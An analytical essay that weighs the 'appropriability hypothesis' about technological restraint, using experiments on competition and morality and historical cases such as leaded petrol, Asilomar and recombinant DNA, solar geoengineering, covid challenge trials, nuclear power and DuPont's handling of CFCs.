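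Having rivals removed most of the moral deterrent in these experiments, whereas in the decision rule for firms it reduced only the weight of the firm's own expected loss. After the multi-unit markets, participants also underestimated one another's morals. If managers underestimate their competitors in the same way, they will abandon restraint in some cases where their rivals would have kept to it.

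### Competition in 45 experiments

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, measured how far any one of these designs can be trusted. They invited research teams to each design an online experiment, with a competitive condition and a control, on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of these designs, about 400 to each.

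The designs differed widely. In one, participants earned £0.10 for every puzzle they claimed to have solved, plus £0.70 in the competitive condition if they claimed more than a randomly chosen rival. In another, groups of 25 competed for a £10 bonus, and participants then divided £0.50 between themselves and a charity.

Competition made behaviour worse by an average of 0.086 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. The half of the designs that other teams rated highest for quality provided no convincing evidence of an average effect.

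The true effect of competition varied across designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. Four designs showed a clear harmful effect and one showed a clear beneficial effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Whether people competed for money made no clear difference, but the study had little power to detect one.

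These results count against any general claim that competition corrupts people. They are weaker evidence about the replacement excuse, because in most of the designs, no rival would have done the same harm if the participant had not cheated or kept the money. Still, the rise from 16 to 83 percent in Ziegler's markets comes from one family of designs, and Huber and colleagues give good reason to expect a different figure from another.

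### Changing the size of the gain

The appropriability hypothesis is about the size of the private gain, but few experiments are designed to vary it. The best evidence comes from price lists, on which participants accept or refuse each of a series of amounts. In the leprosy experiment, people who decided alone accepted or refused each possible whole-franc split of the 20 francs between themselves and a passive partner. The total gain was always 20 francs and the harm was always one lost donation. Only the decider's share changed, so the list is a small-scale test of the hypothesis.

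When people decided once, 41 percent were willing to accept half of the money or less, and 62 percent would accept some share up to the whole. Restraint weakened as the private share grew. The true effect of private gain may be larger, because a bigger share for the decider also left less for the partner, and some people may have refused the largest shares as unfair.

A modest change in individuals' willingness to refuse matters more when restraint depends on several people, because it can decide whether the group's restraint lasts. If five such people decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is about 7 percent when each can keep half of the money and below 1 percent when each can keep all of it.

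In a version of the mouse experiment with offers up to €50, 27 percent of people refused even the highest offer, according to a passage from Falk and Szech on the web page *Markets Tempt*. The other 73 percent would accept some amount up to €50, compared with 46 percent of a separate group who faced a single offer of €10. The share who accepted was therefore less than twice as large, although the maximum offer was five times as high. In Ziegler's markets, by contrast, a tiny gain was enough for most people once they thought that refusing would achieve nothing.

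More money can also favour restraint when it comes as income rather than as a reward for harm. Bartling, Valero and Weber varied how much consumers had to spend in a laboratory market, and those with higher incomes bought a larger share of responsible products. Sutter and co-authors found that the threat of a monetary penalty also improved behaviour, both when people decided alone and when they traded in a market. Removing people's anonymity had different effects in the two settings, so it seems less reliable than a fine.

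Experiments that simulate a technology race are rarer still. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, as the title indicates, trailing a rival pushed players towards unsafe development. This suggests that contested value drives unsafe development more than the private share does, because the prize is the same size whether a player is ahead or behind.

### From participants to companies

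Random assignment lets these experiments establish cause and effect, which case histories seldom can. Their results also have some connection to behavior outside the laboratory. Bartling, Valero and colleagues cite work by Engelmann and co-authors in which a preference for responsible products in the experiments predicted willingness to pay more for them in real shops.

Companies differ from participants in ways that could change the results in either direction. A participant decides alone or with one partner, while a company's decision passes through managers, a board and investors, any of whom can feel that someone else is responsible. Falk and Szech reported that people in groups were more willing to let mice die when no single member's choice clearly determined the outcome.

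Employees also choose where to work. Ziegler and colleagues describe an experiment by Schneider, Brun and Weber in which morally questionable tasks came to pay higher wages and workers who objected to them less tended to take them. A company that pursues a dangerous technology may therefore employ people who object to it less than a random group of students would.

On the other hand, a hierarchy can restrain harm. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou (2010) created two-person firms whose production earned money but hurt an outsider. Letting the two people talk reduced the harm when a manager decided how much to produce and an employee could carry out the decision or quit, but it had no effect when they decided as equals. The statistical evidence for the reduction was weak. Companies also have reputations to protect, whereas most participants in these experiments are anonymous and never meet again.

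The largest gap between these experiments and firms' decisions is the amount of money at stake. The highest offer in the mouse experiment was €50, and no price list can show whether the quarter of participants who refused it would also refuse a much larger sum, or whether a board would refuse billions on behalf of its shareholders.

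## Cases in which the benefits would have been widely spread

Laboratory experiments involve tiny sums, but the subjects of Heninger's case studies (solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials for covid vaccines) could have brought benefits worth billions or even trillions of dollars. Most of those benefits would have gone to people who would never have paid a developer for them, so the appropriability hypothesis predicts that restraint would have been fairly easy.

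### Solar geoengineering

The most widely discussed form of solar geoengineering is spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Volcanoes do this naturally, and the Earth's surface was about 0.5 °C cooler the year after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger expected deliberate spraying to bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, mostly from avoided climate damage, at a direct cost of $1–10 billion. Side effects, such as less sunlight for solar panels and possibly lower crop yields, would probably cost $100 billion a year or less.

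The direct cost of stratospheric aerosol injection depends on the amount of cooling sought. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs in the First 15 Years*, calculated an average of $2.25 billion a year for a programme that starts small and grows. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) gives a cost of about $18 billion a year for each degree Celsius of warming avoided, which only a large economy, or a coalition that includes one, could afford.

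Heninger went through the actors who might have been tempted:

| Actor | Possible gain | What limits the temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition of countries | Most of the $1–10 trillion a year | Many governments would have to agree on something controversial |
| Large country | Roughly $10 billion a year beyond its current climate policies | Nobody has measured the effects and risks outdoors |
| Coastal city | Lower flood losses, which in some cities exceed the cost of geoengineering | Levees and dikes cost about the same or less |
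| Oil company | Protection for a market that climate policy might eliminate | A backlash could close important markets to it |

A large country acting alone could therefore expect between 0.1 and 1 percent of the global benefit. A full degree of cooling would cost it $18 billion a year, at least $8 billion more than Heninger assumed, which would eliminate most or all of its gain. Even the full $10 billion would be a weak incentive for a great power, since the world was spending almost $1,000 billion a year on armed forces in the mid-2000s.

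The largest oil companies earn $10–25 billion a year. To gauge how much protecting their market was worth to them, Heninger looked at what they already spend on it. Some have spent tens of millions of dollars a year on climate denial, which is far too little to fund geoengineering, and some have put a few billion a year into green investments, which might be enough. But an oil company that paid to cool the planet would also have protected all its rivals, even if they paid nothing.

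Climate scientists stopped geoengineering at the earliest possible stage by not working on it. Heninger counts only one or two papers a year on the subject before 2006. Ben Kravitz, who entered the field in 2007, recalls in SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026) that he read everything ever published on it in a couple of days. Critics feared that research into a backup plan would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions, according to an article in the EuTRACE Journal (2013).

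Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on atmospheric chemistry, broke the taboo in 2006. His essay *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* described efforts to cut emissions as "grossly unsuccessful" and argued that research on geoengineering "should not be tabooed". He still thought cutting emissions was by far the better solution, and recommended starting with computer models and running small tests in the atmosphere later. The journal printed six critical commentaries alongside the essay. By 2009, scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year on geoengineering.

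Ina Möller, a political scientist who also contributed to the SRM360 collection, doubts that one essay did all this. Advisers to the American government had discussed reflecting more sunlight as early as 1965, and research and defence organisations were already holding workshops on geoengineering in 2003 and 2004. Whether or not she is right, the end of the taboo had no visible connection with profit, and Crutzen had nothing to sell. Frustration with climate policy explains the timing better than the appropriability hypothesis does.

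Researchers modelled geoengineering but did not carry out the outdoor tests. In 2012, British researchers on the SPICE project planned to pump about 150 litres of water up a one-kilometre hose attached to a balloon. *Canceled* (Cressey, 2012) reported that the project's leader, Matthew Watson, gave two main reasons for calling off the test: no agreed rules governed such experiments, and people connected with the project had applied for a patent on related equipment, which the rest of the team learned only a year after the project began. One of the applicants, the engineer Hugh Hunt, expected no revenue from the patent and said any income would go to climate charities. But some of the team worried that opponents would accuse them of profiting, according to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*.

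A private claim on the technology therefore helped to stop it, contrary to the hypothesis that such claims weaken restraint. The patent added almost nothing to the expected profit in the decision rule, because there were no customers, but it added substantially to the penalty. Hunt concluded that climate scientists distrust intellectual property. James Wilsdon noted that David Keith, a leading geoengineering researcher then at Harvard, wanted to ban all patents on methods of reflecting sunlight.

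Keith's own project, SCoPEx, also failed. The Harvard team planned to test its equipment on a balloon flight over Kiruna, Sweden, in June 2021. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that the flight would release no particles. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the flight be cancelled, and the Swedish Space Corporation called it off. Harvard abandoned the experiment in March 2024. Keith told Frumkin and Peng (*Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*, 2024) that critical news coverage and pressure from activists had made it hard to go ahead.

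Heninger argues that these small defeats also prevent the large programme, because governments seem unwilling to deploy geoengineering until outdoor experiments have measured its effects. Korzekwa points out that the opponents' reasoning is circular, because they object that nobody has shown the experiments to be safe while stopping the experiments that could show it. Restraining a technology at this stage also takes little effort, since activists had to defeat a balloon flight from which nobody expected to profit, long before any company or country had a large sum to defend.

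This assumes that geoengineering would do more good than harm. Heninger considers its risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025) warn that it could create new ecological and security threats. Governments that share their view may have held back out of ordinary prudence, because they expected to be worse off themselves. Companies had almost nothing to gain until start-ups began to sell small amounts of cooling in about 2022. The history of geoengineering before then is therefore consistent with the hypothesis, but it cannot show what would have happened if companies could have captured a large share of the benefits.

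### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers have to wait for enough of their thousands of participants to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately expose volunteers to it, which avoids the wait and requires fewer people. One covid vaccine was ready on 13 January 2020, according to *We desperately need to talk more about human challenge trials*, but testing took almost another year. Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed challenge trials near the start of the pandemic. Freethink's *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?* reports that scientists at Imperial College London infected volunteers to study the virus, but did not publish their results until March 2022.

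Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials would have brought approval of a covid vaccine forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss from not running them at 100,000 to 1 million lives and $1–10 trillion. The two estimates roughly agree if each person who died of covid lost about ten years of life. Both may be too high, because a trial on a small number of healthy young volunteers would have revealed little about rare side effects or about how well a vaccine protected the old, and regulators might have insisted on a large trial as well.

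Pfizer or Moderna would probably have received little of this value, since a later approval mostly postponed their sales. Suppose a manufacturer expected to earn $20 billion from its vaccine, and earlier approval would have brought that income forward by two months. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, receiving the money sooner would have been worth about $0.3 billion to the company, or 0.03 percent of the lowest estimate of the benefit to the world. People who avoided infection because a neighbour had been vaccinated sooner would have paid the company nothing.

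This calculation leaves out competition. If only one manufacturer had used a challenge trial, its two-month lead might have let it take orders from its competitors. If that had raised its expected income by a tenth, the gain would have been $2 billion, six times the gain from earlier sales. Governments reduced this incentive by ordering doses from several manufacturers before the trials had finished. Drug companies also spend billions of dollars a year on trials, so they had some reason to want a faster method even if it won them no customers.

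In any case, the companies did not have the final decision. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 led to the ethics boards that review research on human subjects. People will blame a board if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone will blame it if patients die because a vaccine arrives late. Korzekwa thinks this asymmetry explains how regulators can resist such enormous benefits. Board members also keep none of the profit from a vaccine, so a company that expected ten times as much money would have faced the same refusal.

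Researchers carried out at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, on 25 pathogens, so medicine has no general taboo on them. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes them as indispensable to developing the malaria vaccine R21. But doctors can cure malaria, and in 2020 they had no reliable treatment for covid. The objection to covid challenge trials was therefore to the particular risk of infecting volunteers with a disease doctors couldn't reliably treat, and boards with legal authority enforced it. The low private gain may explain why manufacturers did not lobby harder for permission, but it doesn't explain why they obeyed the boards.

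### Does nuclear power belong here?

In a case study of nuclear power for the same AI Impacts series (2023), Heninger considered what the United States would gain if a fifth of its electricity came from new nuclear plants instead of coal, under regulations that made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. A fifth of American electricity is about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, so the country would save $16 billion a year. It would also avoid about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution and $30 billion a year in climate damage.

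Utilities and reactor makers could have hoped to keep part of only the $16 billion that passes through the electricity market. That is less than 7 percent of the total benefit, which is about $246 billion a year if each life saved is valued at $10 million, close to the value American agencies use. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would prevent about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage a year, but the direct saving would be close to zero. On these figures, the benefits of building new plants were widely spread.

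Owners of existing plants, by contrast, had a strong financial reason to keep them running. Heninger cites an estimate that electricity from an existing American plant costs $29 per megawatt-hour, compared with $129–198 from a new one, because most of the expense is in construction. Italian voters and the German government still chose to close their countries' plants.

In a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, 70 to 80 percent of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions, and Italy shut its four plants by 1990. A later government estimated that this had cost the country more than €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011. In Germany, Angela Merkel's government decided to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. Heninger cites research by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which found that closing half the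 German plants raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, added $1.8 billion a year in climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The closures also avoided waste and accident risks valued at $0.2 billion a year.

The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Utilities stopped ordering reactors because there was little profit left in them, not out of concern for others.

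Analysts disagree about how much of the cost was due to regulation. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, which suggests that the technology is not the main problem. But ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) calls the Flamanville 3 reactor a financial and policy disaster, even though France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. AIER (2026), a free-market institute, blames both technological complexity and government policy for the American industry's poor performance. The American government also created part of the private stake. It subsidised the industry's costs and took on some of its risks, notably through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

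Nuclear power is therefore a poor example of voluntary restraint, since law and cost stopped companies that wanted to continue. The share of the benefits that firms can capture also cannot explain everything, because France and Italy made opposite choices with access to much the same technology and much the same division between profit and public benefit. French leaders announced their programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate, while Italians voted on theirs soon after an accident.

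Recent events fit the hypothesis better. AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* reports that technology companies now want nuclear electricity for their data centres, and that Microsoft has agreed to buy power from a restarted Three Mile Island plant. In May 2025, the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that governments are weakening nuclear safety rules to support AI. Rich new customers seem to have put pressure on the long-standing restraint on nuclear power, although governments have wanted cheap and secure electricity for much longer than technology companies have.

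### Why a list of restraints is weak evidence

AI Impacts brainstormed, asked around and searched for examples of resisted temptation, then chose promising ones to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint can happen, but it cannot show whether restraint is more likely when private firms capture only a small share of the benefits, because the collection leaves out technologies that nobody restrained.

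Suppose developers could keep little of the benefit from 80 of 100 dangerous technologies and much of the benefit from the other 20, and restraint held for one in ten of each group. A historian who looked only at the successes would find eight where developers could keep little and two where they could keep much. Restraint would seem four times as likely in the first group, although the rate was the same in both. The imbalance is realistic, since inventors usually keep only a small part of the value they create. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing how often restraint failed in each group.

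When the temptation is weak, restraint can also be mistaken for evidence of a strong norm. If a company gives up a profit of $0.3 billion, that shows only that it expected to lose more than that by going ahead, whether $0.4 billion or $40 billion.

Matthijs Maas, who has worked on AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compiled about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, but cautioned that many need much more investigation. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, Maas argued that people underestimate how common restraint has been. They remember the weapons that states built better than the ones states decided against, and they tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

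Some technologies on Maas's list seem to have been abandoned or delayed for reasons other than deliberate restraint. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in early twentieth-century America partly to drivers who came to see petrol cars as more masculine. One reader replied that poor batteries were a far more plausible reason, and that many other cases might also have technical or economic explanations. Another answered that such causes are hard to separate, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand crank. That is a fair point, but it makes the case almost useless as evidence of restraint. Other examples involve no decision to hold back, such as the flying shuttle, which weavers went without for some five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it.

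Maas accepts that some projects ended because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of political instability or infighting. Genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive in only a few cases. The list is better evidence that technologies are not inevitable than that people often stop them for moral reasons.

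Many of Maas's examples are also military, and a state that builds a weapon keeps most of the benefit for itself. Yet states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". These cases could count against a broad version of the hypothesis that covers governments as well as firms. How much they count depends on why each programme ended, because a state that gave up a weapon due to its expense or an ally's protection had less reason to build it.

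Maas names some conditions that seem to have helped a single actor hold back, including public aversion, control by one institution, and a long, uncertain development path with no profitable uses along the way. The last is close to the appropriability hypothesis, though Maas did not set out to test it. Technologies that companies could have sold would be better tests. AI Impacts lists several that it has not investigated, such as fracking, genetically modified crops and recreational drugs.

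## Cases in which firms stood to profit

A technology that a company can sell is a harder test of restraint than one whose benefits go mostly to the public. With leaded petrol and recombinant DNA, the pursuit of profit appears to have overridden caution. DuPont's withdrawal from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and Monsanto's promise not to sell sterile seeds appear to show the opposite. People remember these four cases because they were dramatic, so the selection problem applies here too, and the cases cannot show how often restraint fails. But the records are detailed enough to show how profit influenced decisions at each step. They also show that a company's willingness to give up a technology depends on what it could earn from a substitute.

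### Leaded petrol

Knock, an uncontrolled burning of fuel that rattles an engine, limited the power and efficiency of early cars. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol would stop it. *ETHYL* (Kovarik 2005) reports that a penny's worth was enough for a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who ran GM's fuel research, calculated in 1923 that the company could capture 20 percent of the petrol market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

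Ethyl alcohol, or ethanol, also stopped knock when it made up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel. GM's choice is usually explained, a little too simply, by its ability to patent the lead additive but not ethanol, which anyone could distil from crops. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) shows that Midgley applied for a patent in 1920 on a blend of alcohol with one type of petrol, but a patent on one blend would not have stopped rivals from mixing alcohol with other types. Frank Howard, a patent attorney who advised Standard Oil of New Jersey, wrote that an oil producer with exclusive rights to an antiknock fuel "could absolutely dominate the entire motor fuel market". Ethanol would also have replaced up to a fifth of the petrol in every gallon, while lead replaced almost none.

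Ethanol had other disadvantages. Prohibition made it hard to obtain even for experiments, and American distillers produced less than 4 percent of what the country's cars would have needed to run on it alone, so a 20 percent blend in all petrol would have required at least a fivefold increase in production. But GM's chemist T. A. Boyd estimated that replacing petrol completely would take 46 percent of the country's foodstuffs, which implies less than a tenth for a 20 percent blend, an expensive but not absurd amount. GM's researchers expected to need alcohol eventually, because they thought American oil might run out within decades. They saw lead as a way to introduce high-compression engines that could later switch to alcohol. The company lost interest in this plan when oil proved plentiful and lead profitable.

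Scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT warned GM about lead before it went on sale. The United States Public Health Service asked whether it might seriously threaten public health, and Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. Sales began in February 1923. That year Irénée du Pont, whose company would manufacture the additive, told a senior colleague to treat the project "like a war order", partly because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors. The hurry came from contested value, the part of the profit that depends on being first to market, as well as from the size of the private share.

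In October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's new lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and became violent. Five died within about a week, and Kovarik elsewhere puts the toll there at seven. Others had already died at plants run by GM and DuPont. DuPont engineers who visited Bayway a month before the disaster had found its safety precautions "grossly inadequate". At a press conference, Midgley poured the additive over his hands to show it was harmless and blamed the workers for not following instructions. New Jersey shut the plant and, like New York City and Philadelphia, banned sales of leaded petrol.

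In early May 1925, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to market the additive, suspended sales until the federal government had investigated the danger. Because Ethyl controlled the additive, no rival could sell it, and Ethyl's decision alone took leaded petrol off the market. A patent can make restraint more costly for its owner but easier to carry out. Ethyl was not acting from conscience alone, since sales bans had already closed important markets, and Kettering later recalled that the directors "were very much afraid".

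The Surgeon General's conference met in Washington on 20 May 1925, with more than 100 people from industry and public health. Kettering and Howard, by then a Standard Oil executive, defended lead mainly by arguing that it had no practical substitute. Howard called the additive a "gift from heaven" that the industry would not give up because of a possible hazard. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, told Kettering that thousands of things would be better than lead. The organisers had planned to hear from inventors of other additives, but they dropped this at the last minute and finished in one day instead of four or five. A few months later, Howard wrote privately to Kettering that Standard Oil's own blend of petrol and benzene prevented knock as well as leaded petrol or better.

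A committee of medical experts then examined garage and filling-station workers in two Ohio cities. It found damage to some red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning. The committee based its judgment of the risk to the public on a test by Ethyl's laboratory, which suggested that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that it had studied few people for a short time and that widespread use might create a different hazard, and it said the investigation must continue.

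Ethyl went back on sale that year, and the independent investigation lapsed for about 40 years. Most of the research in that period came from a laboratory run by Robert Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical director. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986.

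The 1925 suspension ended because the committee decided that the condition for ending it had been met, partly on evidence from the firm that wanted to resume sales. No company broke the suspension. The expected profit then gave the industry a reason to pay for reassuring research, while nobody had as much to gain from proving the case for ethanol. This supports the appropriability hypothesis, though not in the way the simple decision rule suggests, because the money did more to weaken the evidence for restraint than to tempt anyone into defying it. However, the committee's members were not all industry allies, and the evidence of harm to the general public was thin in 1926, so they might have allowed a less profitable additive too.

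### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. A bacterium that receives this DNA copies it and may produce the protein it encodes. The technique therefore raised hopes of cheap insulin, but also fears of bacteria that could spread cancer or resist antibiotics.

The first restraint came from a single laboratory. The historian Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When Mertz mentioned the plan at a summer course in 1971, the instructor, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz gave it up, and Berg suspended similar work in the laboratory that winter. In 1972 Mertz found a much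 easier way to join pieces of DNA and used it to make the hybrid molecules, but she destroyed them without putting them into bacteria.

Other scientists soon used the method. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), copied combinations of bacterial genes in *E. coli* in 1973. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they then did the same with frog DNA. This partly fits the argument that "if I do not do it, someone else will", because Mertz's restraint did not stop gene cloning and Berg's group lost the credit for being first as a result. But Cohen, Boyer and Morrow did not use tumour viruses, so the experiment that had alarmed Pollack still did not happen.

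In May 1974, a *New York Times* article about bacteria that might produce insulin caught the attention of Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents. The commercial and the cautious responses to the technique then developed side by side:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June 1974 | Cohen submits an invention disclosure to Stanford |
| 26 July 1974 | A committee led by Berg publishes a letter calling for a moratorium, which Cohen and Boyer also sign |
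| November 1974 | Stanford applies for a patent on the technique |
| 24 February 1975 | The Asilomar conference on the risks opens in California |
| 31 March 1975 | The Patent Office accepts most of the claims on the process in an initial decision |
| April 1976 | Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson found Genentech |

The 1974 Berg letter asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new kinds of drug resistance or link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium lasted seven months, until the 1975 Asilomar conference replaced it with safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued its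 own guidelines in mid-1976.

Applying for a patent did not breach the moratorium, and the dates in the table need not mean that the signatories urged restraint while planning to profit. The timing reflects American law, which gave inventors a year from their first publication to apply, and Cohen and Boyer had published in November 1973. Cohen also said that the university had taken the initiative and that he would not profit personally. The dates show that a moratorium could hold while its signatories had a commercial stake, at least for seven months in which nobody had a product to sell.

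The patent did cause distrust. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims to the invention, and Morrow asked how Stanford could patent work that the NIH had largely paid for. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would disrupt the discussion of safety. Reimers reported to a Stanford administrator that scientists were questioning the university's motives because it was filing for a patent while advising others to "go slow".

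Stanford argued that owning the patent could make the research safer. Cohen said in 1976 that the university would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines, which otherwise did not bind companies. A patent holder can refuse a licence to anyone who behaves recklessly, so the idea is sound in principle. But Reimers had already conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' conduct, and Yi finds little evidence that the patent controlled the race to clone the insulin gene.

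The best-known breach in that race occurred at a university. In January 1977, Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, began to clone the rat insulin gene with a plasmid called pBR322. The NIH had approved this plasmid but not yet certified it, a distinction that Ullrich missed. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones until early March, and later destroyed them. It then published a result that it said came from a different, certified plasmid. Some people doubted this because the laboratory had finished the experiment only three weeks after the certification. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The scientists were competing for credit as well as money, and the history does not separate the two motives.

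Genentech found a legal way around the rules on cloning the human insulin gene. Cloning the natural gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, because fragments of human DNA might carry unknown viral genes. Boyer hired Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, two chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build the gene artificially. The guidelines did not restrict this method, and the company's scientists produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978. The method also served the purpose of the rules, since an artificial gene contains no stray viral DNA. The rules had made the safer method more commercially attractive to a firm with a lot to gain.

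The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978, after scientists learned that bacteria could not easily use the natural genes of higher organisms, which made the feared accidents less likely. Berg later gave a more cynical explanation for why Congress, which had considered harsh restrictions, left the technique alone. He said in an interview that the founding of Genentech and its first share issue had "obliterated the concerns" (quoted in Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The share issue cannot have started the relaxation, because it came almost two years later, in October 1980. The prospect of an industry may well have contributed. But the best reason to relax the rules was that the danger turned out to be small, and restraint has not failed when it ends for that reason.

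### Whether commerce makes agreement harder

Berg came to believe that a conference like Asilomar works only if it happens early. Once corporate scientists dominate a field, Berg wrote in 2008, "it will simply be too late" to find common cause with the public about regulation. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* explains that most scientists who used recombinant DNA in the 1970s worked for public institutions, so they could meet and say what they thought, but economic self-interest now affects many such issues. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, also thought a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today, because there are more scientists and they compete more fiercely.

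Firms may still obey rules they had no part in making. The NIH could withdraw funding from universities but not from companies, and many people expected companies to ignore its guidelines. Grace reports that companies followed them more rigorously than most academic organisations did. Companies had money for secure laboratories, and residents of the towns where they had plants could picket them.

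This claim rests mainly on interviews with Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of the conference, and not on inspections. Compliance was also easy at first. Berg recalled that for five or ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technology. Later compliance was imperfect. In 1982 a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Still, the reported pattern counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that the actors with the most to earn break the rules first. A company with a valuable plant also has a reason to comply, because it could lose the plant if it angers the town.

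Cambridge, one of the towns most suspicious of recombinant DNA research, halted some of it in 1976 and passed rules in 1977 that were stricter than the NIH's. Yet Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the industry around Boston, found that firms there came to prefer places with established rules. Some companies in California did choose their locations to avoid local rules. Cetus, for example, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville instead of neighbouring Berkeley.

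Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980, two years after the city had accidentally repealed its rules. The company helped to bring them back. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to an annual review of its permit, because the review could have let the city close a building on which the company was about to spend millions of dollars. The city council passed the new rules in 1981 by eight votes to one, with an annual inspection in place of the review.

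Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried to open in Somerville, a neighbouring city that had no rules. About 200 residents questioned the plan at a meeting, the city considered a complete ban, and the company dropped the plan. It opened in Boston after another dispute and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Banks and landlords later asked Cambridge for proof that the city had approved a biotechnology firm before they would lend or lease to it. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had passed their own rules.

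The rules were one attraction, but Biogen's scientists also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and Boston's industry might have grown without any local regulation. The companies also wanted rules that let them proceed, and they might not have welcomed a long moratorium. Scheffler's evidence still shows that an expectation of profit can lead firms to want regulation that restrains them, provided that the regulation is predictable and allows the business to exist.

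### DuPont and CFCs

Midgley's team at GM also developed CFCs as refrigerants in the late 1920s. CFCs do not burn and are not poisonous, and manufacturers later used them in fridges, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

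DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, with roughly a quarter of the world market. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. DuPont made this promise alone, unlike the codes that chemical companies later adopted together, and would itself decide whether the evidence was good enough.

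The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but DuPont, which made CFCs, opposed further limits and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont came to support international limits in 1986, and in September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of CFCs by about the end of the century.

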